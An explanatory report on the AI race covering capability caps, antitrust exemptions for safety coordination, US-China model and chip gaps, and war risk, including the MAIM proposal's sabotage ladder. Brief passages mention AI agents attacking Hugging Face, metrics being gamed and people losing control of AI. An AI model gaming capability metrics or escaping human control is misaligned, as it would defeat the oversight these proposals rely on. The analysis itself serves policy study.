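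perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text.

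Limits on compute also have a gap. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A cap set above that figure would not have restricted those models. These problems also matter legally, because developers that want the European exemption must show that their restriction produces the promised benefit, which is difficult if companies can get around the metric it uses.

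If labs agreed to respect such limits, they would also be agreeing to cap capability, which is the riskiest of the four kinds of agreement. Altman's view that nobody needs to wait for an exemption is easier to defend for shared tests than for a cap on capability.

### Is the request for an exemption a ruse?

The companies' request met with suspicion across the political spectrum. Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving his personal opinion. He argued that regulation would keep newcomers out, while the exemption would free existing companies from competing with one another. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The Trump administration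 called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in their *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they accept that companies may need to hold safety talks and offer a way to structure them. An exemption that rivals would abuse is dangerous even if Amodei means well, so the companies' motives cannot settle the matter, just as they cannot settle the charge of regulatory capture.

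Who gains from a limit on AI development depends on the form it takes. If one developer is six months ahead and all developers agree to advance at half speed, the leader stays in front and its rivals give up their best chance to overtake. If they agree on a fixed ceiling instead, the leader has to stop there while the others catch up. A ceiling therefore protects a lead less, and it would give customers several equally good models to choose from. Amodei proposed a limit on the rate of progress and wrote that pacing could work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic had the leading model in November, so a competition authority would have reason to examine that claim closely. OpenAI, in second place, proposed ceilings. Both plans suit the companies that proposed them, though each company may sincerely believe in its own.

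The scope of the exemption matters just as much. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations. Law360 reports that companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Letting companies discuss a dangerous test result would do little to help a cartel, but letting them agree on release dates would help one a great deal, especially if nobody outside could check whether a delay had improved safety.

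### Narrower tools

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether developers that coordinate for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another objected to letting officials trade competition for safety at all, because officials would soon have to consider every other social goal too. The panel's opposition to an exemption for business carries more weight because the Chamber is a business lobby, but the Chamber published the answers without naming the experts or saying how many held each view.

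**Agency guidance** would be the quickest tool. The Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. Under them, the agencies presumed a research collaboration lawful if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. An agreement that included every frontier developer would leave no such rivals, so reviving the old text would not be enough. A better precedent is the agencies' 2014 statement that sharing information about cyberattacks should not normally raise antitrust concerns. The agencies can easily amend guidance as technology changes, but a new administration can withdraw it, and it does not bind private plaintiffs.

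Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific proposal. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to answer. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured this approach. Developers would have to write down exactly what they want to do, which would help show whether they want a narrow waiver or a broad one. However, a favourable letter states only the department's present intention, and a refusal to answer could leave the companies more worried than before. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* suggests that this may be why no frontier lab had asked for a letter by 2025.

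**A narrow statute** could give firmer protection. Congress has already exempted companies that exchange information about cyber threats from antitrust law, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for the risks of frontier models. Its draft covers the exchange of "information or assistance", which would protect warnings about a dangerous capability but might not protect an agreement to delay a release. Congress could also amend the research statute to allow pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review. Earlier in 2026, senators tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

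**A government-run process** would take the decision away from the companies. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president bring companies together to make voluntary agreements for national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. Officials could attend the meetings, keep prices and customers off the agenda, and end the agreement when it was no longer needed. But the process would give more power to an administration that has reviewed models under a framework it does not publish. A public law would be a safer way to set a lasting limit on the speed of development.

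Guidance and review letters are probably enough for sharing research and agreeing on tests, most of which is already lawful. They are too weak for an agreement to cap capability, because a company that gives up billions of dollars in sales needs to know that its rivals must do the same and that a court will not make it pay damages for agreeing.

### A lawsuit to stop the race

On 12 November, a group of nonprofits that includes Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

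The subscribers in the September case say that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, while the nonprofits say that it is unfair to carry on. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI business therefore face both accusations. The two claims are legally compatible, because a company can be forbidden to make a private agreement and still have a duty to stop doing something dangerous. If a judge ordered all the defendants to halt, they would not need to agree to do so, and the antitrust problem would disappear.

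The nonprofits have a difficult case. Californian courts can order a company to stop an unfair practice, but judges usually deal with practices that have already caused harm, such as misleading advertisements and hidden fees. Here a judge would have to decide how likely a future catastrophe is and which research might cause it. The executives' warnings show that they take the danger seriously, but not that any particular model is unsafe. A judge could more easily require a specific precaution, such as an outside test before release, than supervise a halt to a whole field of research. Either order would bind only the companies in the case, and Chinese developers would be free to continue.

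## Can a lead in AI change the balance of power?

A better AI model gives a state power only if it can be used to make the economy grow faster, break into a rival's computers, improve the armed forces or undermine a rival's nuclear weapons. People who think the country with the best AI will dominate the others would be alarmed if Chinese developers carried on alone, but each of these uses depends on different conditions, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

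### Growth, hacking and weapons

AI can shift the balance of power through economic growth only if it raises output substantially and much of the gain stays in the leading country. Suppose two equal economies grow by 2% a year, and AI raises growth in one of them to 3%. After 20 years that economy is about 22% larger than the other, which matters but is hardly enough for it to dominate. If AI raised its growth to 10%, it would be about 4.5 times as large. AI has not yet raised any country's growth to near that rate. The gains may also be hard to keep at home, because prices fall and other countries can soon buy equally capable AI cheaply.

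For wealth from AI to change the balance of power, a country must be able to turn it into power over other states. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that nuclear weapons have weakened the link between wealth and power. Before 1945, a state needed a large economy or strong allies to keep invaders out. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to invade. A country that AI had made rich could still offer more aid, build more bases and hold out longer in a trade dispute.

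The evidence is better for cyber operations. A lead matters here if AI finds flaws faster than a rival can repair them and the attacker can then do significant damage. AI can find flaws, as OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face.

A lead in hacking may not last. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined the Chinese model Kimi K3, including its ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Three months later, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 81% on a hacking test on which Kimi K3 had scored 33%. The score rose even though the developer had removed material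 on cyberattacks from the training data, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

It is less clear how much damage a state could do with such skills, because defenders can use AI to find and repair the same flaws. Fearon worries most about a case in which only one side can both repair its own systems and disable the other's command networks. That side could fight much better, at least for a while.

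In military planning and autonomous weapons, armed forces have to produce new equipment and learn to use it before the enemy adapts. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that Anthropic's Claude has already supported American operations in Iran. Fearon points out that drones, an earlier technology, helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold off Russian advances. These examples show that early adopters can win territory, but none of them changed which states are great powers.

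Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and aim make them easier to find and hit. Since new weapons also have to be manufactured, he thinks the biggest military gains may go to whichever country makes its arms industry much more efficient. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects a much larger change in military power than Fearon does, but he too thinks much depends on industry, and he wants the United States and Europe to reverse the decline of their defence and industrial sectors. If they are right, a country with slightly worse models but many more factories could end up militarily stronger.

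### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A nuclear state is fairly safe from conquest as long as it can strike back after an attack. AI would change this if it let an attacker destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons at once, or shoot down nearly all the missiles fired in reply. To destroy the weapons, the attacker would have to find submarines at sea and truck-mounted launchers on land.

Fearon doubts that AI could do either reliably. One problem is that many things have to go right together. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 50 weapons and has a 99% chance of hitting each. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying them all is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. That leaves about a 39% chance that at least one survives, and one is enough to destroy a city. The attacker also could not be sure of the 99% figure, because nobody can rehearse such an attack.

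The rival can also take countermeasures, many of them fairly cheap. It can use decoys to multiply the number of targets. If a commander chooses a route by tossing a coin, even a superintelligence can't predict the choice. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, a suggestion that Fearon credits to a colleague.

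Missile defence has similar problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state can deliver a bomb without a missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

Fearon's argument is a strong reply to the idea that a capable enough AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, but it is weaker on timing. New submarines and bases take years to build, and a state that does not notice the danger will not start building them. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces. He also accepts that the measures states take in response, such as hiding small nuclear bombs inside a rival's country, could be costly and dangerous.

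Nuclear deterrence also protects only some of what states care about. It doesn't protect countries that lack both nuclear weapons and a nuclear-armed ally, and even a nuclear power may not risk annihilation over a minor island. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more therefore has an advantage, even if its army is weaker. AI could still affect a conventional fight over such territory. Fearon thinks better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

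His greater fear is that AI will shift power from states to small groups by helping those groups make biological or chemical weapons. A lead over other states would do little to prevent that.

### Inventing AI or using it

Even where AI brings power, its inventor may not benefit. Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that inventing a military technology usually matters less than how armed forces organise themselves to use it. Britain built the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, but in the Second World War the Japanese and American navies showed what carriers could do. Horowitz also expected commercial AI to spread quickly, so a lead in it would not last long.

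Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, raise a country's power only as they spread through many industries, which takes decades. In his account, the countries that train large numbers of ordinary engineers gain the most. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power, partly because it spread machine tools and mass production through its factories.

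A country whose hospitals, factories and tax offices all use a fairly good model may gain more than one that owns the best model but uses it mainly for chatbots. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, the AI systems that spread first will also shape standards in other countries.

AI may spread faster than electricity did. Electrification took so long partly because people had to redesign factories around the electric motor, whereas an AI agent can itself rewrite a company's software and teach the staff to use it. Faster adoption would not necessarily favour the inventor, since users of a rival's model would get the same help.

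### How far behind are Chinese models?

The adoption argument is most convincing if other countries can get good models soon after the leader does. Published estimates of the American lead vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3%. Two months later, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, found no Chinese model in the top ten of a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

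Much of this difference comes from the tests. Two students who score 97 and 94 on an easy exam look about equally able, but a harder exam may put them 18 marks apart. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) added harder coding and science tasks to its index and based 60% of it on tests whose questions or answers are private. On the revised index, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

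Private test questions matter because developers can train on public ones, whether or not they mean to. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison based on 17 tests, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Estimates of the lag in months agree somewhat better. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the Chinese GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in cyber skills, matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only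 93 days behind in early December. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

It is harder to say whether the gap is growing. Open-weight models caught up quickly at first. In a comparison by SemiAnalysis, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, but by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 had almost matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to its 95.5.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open-weight and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, but their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. 祁 suspects that American companies are instead pulling away because AI now helps them improve AI. One ranking after a change of tests is weak evidence for that,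 and Mozilla's trends could easily stop. Outsiders can compare only released models, and developers may have stronger ones in-house.

### Chips, electricity and export controls

The gap between the United States and China is much wider in computing power than in models. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%, according to *The Myth of the AI Race*, an essay in Foreign Affairs. Segal reports similar shares for May 2025, when the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%.

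These shares are a better guide to how much AI each country can use than to how good its models are. A developer that is short of chips can put most of them into one training run and produce a model almost as good as the best. But it needs chips again whenever anyone uses that model. If two countries have equally good models and one has seven times as much compute, it can run about seven times as many copies. The United States could therefore have a very large lead in the use of AI even if its models are only slightly better.

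How much national power a country gains from having more AI chips depends on what the models running on them do. Many American chips serve customers abroad, and some of the rest are used to write advertisements. China can make up for part of its shortfall in computing power with models that need less of it. People in other countries can also run Chinese open-weight models on their own chips, without using China's.

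China cannot yet make enough good chips itself. In June 2025, a US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, would be able to make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was selling millions. The American weakness is electricity, of which China generates more than twice as much. The historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt compared the two countries in a *Foreign Affairs* essay of October 2026, which appeared in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). They write that the United States has the best chips and models but an ageing grid and too few minerals, while China has power and factories but lacks the most advanced chips.

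*Export controls*, government limits on selling goods abroad, are meant to keep it that way. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and blames the controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. These causes are hard to separate. Epoch AI's seven-month average covers a period when the controls were already in force, so they have not stopped Chinese developers from following closely, though the gap might have closed without them.

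Smuggling weakens the export controls on AI chips. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If that is roughly right, smugglers were supplying China on a similar scale to Huawei. The subject is still contentious, though PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) that Huang now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips.

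China can also retaliate. Henry Farrell argues in *The twilight of tech unilateralism* that the United States is no longer the only country that controls things others cannot do without. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, has said that China "cornered the market" for rare earths, metals needed for many motors and weapons. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which tighter American controls lead China to look for more leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

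### What a six-month lead is worth

If progress is steady, half a year is a modest lead. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its capabilities index, steadily, since September 2024. At that rate, a country that is six months ahead leads by 7 points, and still leads by 7 points a year later. That is slightly less than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at about 8 points.

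Now suppose AI takes over so much AI research that each half-year brings twice as much progress as the one before. The second country goes through the same stages six months later.

| Months since the leader began to accelerate | Lead if progress is steady | Lead if progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 points | 7 points |
| 6 | 7 points | 14 points |
| 12 | 7 points | 28 points |
| 18 | 7 points | 56 points |

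The second country is never more than six months behind, but after 18 months that gap equals 56 points, or four years of progress at today's rate. This is why people who expect AI research to speed itself up take the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage seriously, even though today's leads are short.

The result depends on what the follower can do. If it copies or steals enough to be only three months behind, the lead after 18 months is 28 points instead of 56. If it has too few chips to accelerate at all, the lead is far larger. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the ease of imitation as one of the main disagreements about AI and power. Some people expect rivals to imitate each breakthrough quickly, while others expect imitation to become slower and more expensive.

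The length of the acceleration also matters. Suppose it stops after 18 months, perhaps because experiments need more chips than anyone can make, and progress returns to 7 points every half-year. Six months later, the follower has made the same gains and is only 7 points behind again. The leader has had a very large advantage for less than a year. To keep it, the leader would have to disable the follower before the gap narrows, for instance by crippling its chip industry.

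Turning a lead in AI into a military advantage is the least certain step. A country with vastly better AI would still have to manufacture weapons and defeat a nuclear state's countermeasures, although that state would also have to have them ready in time. Better AI could speed up manufacturing, but factories would still need machines, materials and people.

Some evidence supports the first step. Amodei says that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, and Epoch AI's index rose by only 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. Since reasoning models arrived, however, the index has followed a straight line, with no sign of progress doubling every six months. The index is also an imperfect guide, because a few more points might make a model slightly better at everything or suddenly able to do a whole job.

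### Two suppliers for everyone else

Most countries are not in the AI race but may come to depend on those that are. In *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) warn that competition between the United States and China could leave most countries behind. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) adds that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments control it.

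Niall Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt describe the United States and China as two AI empires. They say the Democratic Republic of Congo and Indonesia supply minerals, while workers in Kenya and the Philippines label data for a few dollars an hour. American and Chinese companies use these to make models, which they sell back at a much higher price. A foreign government may run its services on a model it cannot inspect, and a foreign company may build a product on one whose owner can raise the price or withdraw it overnight. The three writers compare this power to that of Victorian Britain, which controlled coaling stations, canals and telegraph cables that others had to use.

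They think the race may be decided by who can afford it. They argue that a great power can manage only two of three things: leading in technology, keeping its military commitments around the world and paying for generous welfare. In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest on its debt, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defence. Ferguson had already written in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that only money and physics were limiting the race.

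A technological breakthrough can erode the leader's own advantage. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so advanced that it made the rest of the British fleet obsolete. Germany then had to match only the newest ships, not a century of British shipbuilding. A breakthrough in AI could similarly erode an American lead if it made today's data centres less important.

The comparison with empires goes too far in that a country, unlike a colony, can choose whom it depends on. It can buy from both suppliers or download an open-weight model that nobody can switch off. But it still needs chips to run the model, and it relies on others to publish the next one.

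Middle powers, such as Japan, India, South Korea, the Gulf states and the members of the European Union, have several options:

- They can rent the best models, which is quick but leaves them exposed in a dispute.
- They can run open-weight models on their own computers. They get more control, but their models will usually be some months out of date.
- They can specialise in something the two leaders need. The Netherlands has ASML's machines, and Taiwan has TSMC's chip factories.
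- They can try to build everything themselves. In 2024, by Segal's count, the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three.

Tugendhat and Ahlberg's *The Two Empires of AI* reserves the term "sovereignty" for the ability to design, train, operate, secure and deploy advanced AI. By that standard, hardly any country is sovereign. But a country may not need the best model for most purposes. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Such a model could help a tax office as much as a frontier model could. It would be much less useful against an attacker with a frontier model, so a middle power may still need an ally for defence, even if it doesn't need one for other uses of AI.

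Segal doubts that middle powers could ever catch up if AI learned to improve itself. As the example above shows, a country's disadvantage would grow much faster if it were two years behind than if it were six months behind.

### Companies as powers

The American lead in AI belongs largely to private companies. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Segal, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The companies also understand their models better than officials do, so a government may learn late about a new ability or weakness.

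Large technology companies have already used their services to put pressure on weaker states. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*). Segal expects that AI companies could similarly cut a country off from models or compute in a dispute over taxes or rules.

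A strong state can push back against an AI company. After Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, even though the armed forces were using Claude. Companies need electricity, courts and permission to operate, and the US government can withhold all three. A superintelligence might change that. Segal suggests that a company with one could seize power by launching cyberattacks, gaining political influence or designing new weapons.

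For now, a lead held by Anthropic or OpenAI adds to American power only to the extent that the company and the government cooperate. China has tried to make such cooperation routine through a policy of *military-civil fusion*, which speeds the transfer of civilian technology to its armed forces. Segal wants the United States to build a productive and predictable relationship with its developers instead of a politicised one, partly because people abroad are watching that relationship. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline, many customers whose governments had no part in the dispute lost access.

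## Could the race lead to war?

Wars usually leave both sides worse off than a deal would, so it is not obvious why states fight them. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies James Fearon's 1995 answer to AI. If one state has an 80% chance of winning a war over some territory, its rival could hand over about 80% of it, and both would avoid the damage of fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what prevents such a deal. In an AI race, states might mistake each other's precautions for threats, misjudge their own strength, or have no way to make a deal last.

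### Precautions that look like threats

In a *security dilemma*, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. If a man buys a gun because he fears burglars, a nervous neighbour may buy one too, and each then has more reason to fear the other. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the problem in 1978. Sarah Kreps explains, in a collection with colleagues, that the dilemma is most severe when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones.

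States often can't tell whether a rival's AI is meant for peaceful or hostile use. A model that finds flaws in a country's own power grid for repair can look for similar flaws in a rival's grid. A data centre looks much the same from above whether it is used for online shopping or for planning attacks. Kreps adds that companies lead much of the work and have their own timetables. A product launch meant to beat a competitor could look like government policy to officials in another country.

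A security dilemma can drive an arms race for decades without causing a war, as it did between the United States and the Soviet Union. For war to break out, at least one side must also think fighting is better than any deal it can get.

### Misjudged strength

Overconfidence is one reason the race could lead to war. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and a war would do each of them damage worth 0.1. If they agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning, it will accept any deal worth at least 0.5, and the second will accept any worth at least 0.3. That leaves 0.2 to bargain over. But if the first state puts its own chance at 70% and the second puts its own at 60%, they will demand at least 0.6 and 0.5. Those demands add up to 1.1, which is more than the prize is worth, so no division of it can satisfy both.

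States also have reasons to mislead each other. Delaney repeats a story that the Soviet Union flew the same fighter planes over a parade twice so that foreign observers would count too many. Observers have less to count with AI. Satellites can show where a data centre is and roughly how much computing it can do, but not which algorithms it runs or how good an unreleased model is. Spies can find out some of this, as long as they keep their access.

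A state can also lose some capabilities by proving that it has them. It can parade a missile and still fire it later, but if it proves it can break into a rival's network, the rival learns what to repair. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might even enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. It would then overrate its chances for a reason only its opponent knew.

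### A promise nobody can enforce

States that know each other's strength exactly may still fight if that strength is about to change. They face a *commitment problem*, because a state that will soon be much stronger can promise not to exploit its position, but no court can hold it to that promise.

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 in a few years. One is strong but declining, with a 70% chance of winning a war today and a 20% chance later. The winner of a war takes all the prizes from then on, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting.

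If the declining state fights today, it can expect

0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

If it stays at peace, the most the rising state can give it now is the whole of today's prize, worth 1. Later, the rising state has to give it only as much as it could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The best peaceful offer is therefore worth

1 + 0.1 = 1.1,

so the declining state fights.

Another deal would leave both states better off. The rising state can expect only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war today. If the declining state got 1.35 in total and the rising state 0.65, each would get more than it could expect from fighting. But the rising state would have to give up 0.35 of the later prize, when 0.1 would be enough to keep the peace, so the declining state has no reason to believe the rising state would give up that much.

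A smaller shift in power does not cause a war. If the declining state's later chance of winning falls only to 50%, the rising state will have to give it 0.4 of the later prize. Peace is then worth 1.4, which is more than the 1.3 from fighting. Peace and fighting are worth the same when the later chance is 40%.

How long the shift lasts also matters. With two later prizes instead of one, fighting today is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.0. Even if the chance of winning later falls only to 50%, the best peaceful offer is worth 1 + (0.5 × 2 − 0.1) = 1.9. This is less than the value of fighting, so the same modest shift now leads to war.

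AI could cause a large and lasting shift in power if a lead grew into a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would probably gain such an advantage, and that other countries could then no longer make it keep its treaties. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still deter such a country, its rivals have much less to fear from waiting.

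### How likely is a preventive attack?

People have considered preventive war over a new technology before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it attacked neither China nor the Soviet Union.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), considers three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

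The example above suggests why. A declining state with only a 40% chance of winning today can expect 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war. It would do better to accept today's prize, even if it got nothing later. Preventive war is therefore worthwhile only for a state that is strong now. The sole owner of AGI would be strong and would expect its lead to shrink as others caught up, but a state that wanted to stop a rival's project might already be behind.

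A state is also less likely to fight if war would do it more damage. In the example, the declining state chooses not to fight if that damage would exceed 0.4. The damage from a nuclear war would far outweigh any prize, so nuclear powers are more likely to consider a limited attack that they don't expect to escalate.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a RAND paper that lists four variables: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of an attack, its cost, and whether leaders consider conflict inevitable. The example includes the first three, but it assumes the rising state will take everything it can. A declining state that trusted its rival to show restraint would value peace more.

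According to the same RAND paper, the risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise argues that the beliefs that might lead the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

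Advisers who tell governments how powerful AI might become may help to prevent accidents, but they may also give leaders a reason to attack. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks there is a great deal of hype about how military AI will affect deterrence. Such hype can be dangerous, because a state may attack to prevent an advantage that its rival would never have had. For now, Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but also leads them to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

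### Peace through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project, and think the fear of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

They reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it. States will therefore disable such a project before it is finished. If every government knows this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

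1. Spying on a developer's offices, devices and messages.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model, spoiling its training or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Attacks on many data centres, or threats against things unrelated to AI.

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and that a state could not easily protect itself. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars. A rival could sabotage it during construction.

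Hendrycks and colleagues claim that this is already the default, but that states need to maintain it. They want governments to make clear which actions would lead to which responses, put large data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. They also suggest that states reach an understanding not to fortify data centres. The superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason, since a state that felt safe from retaliation might have been more willing to attack.

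The comparison with nuclear deterrence is the weakest part of the MAIM proposal. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and check whether MAIM has each one.

| Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotaging AI |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line | AI improves gradually, with no obvious line |
| States can see missiles coming | A state might hide its project, or a rival might misjudge it |
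| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Uncertain |
| Retaliation almost certainly works | Uncertain, since a state could rebuild or move its project |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | Uncertain, since people could lose control of an AI |
| Both sides understand the situation | Not yet |

### Could a rival see the danger in time?

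Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects such a project to take months to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' projects.

David Abecassis disagrees in *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He thinks the acceleration might be too fast for a rival to detect and answer. It might also begin too gradually to prompt an attack. Suppose AI does 30% of a developer's research in spring, 40% in summer and 50% in autumn. A rival would have no obvious reason to attack in any single month, even though the developer keeps getting closer to the line.

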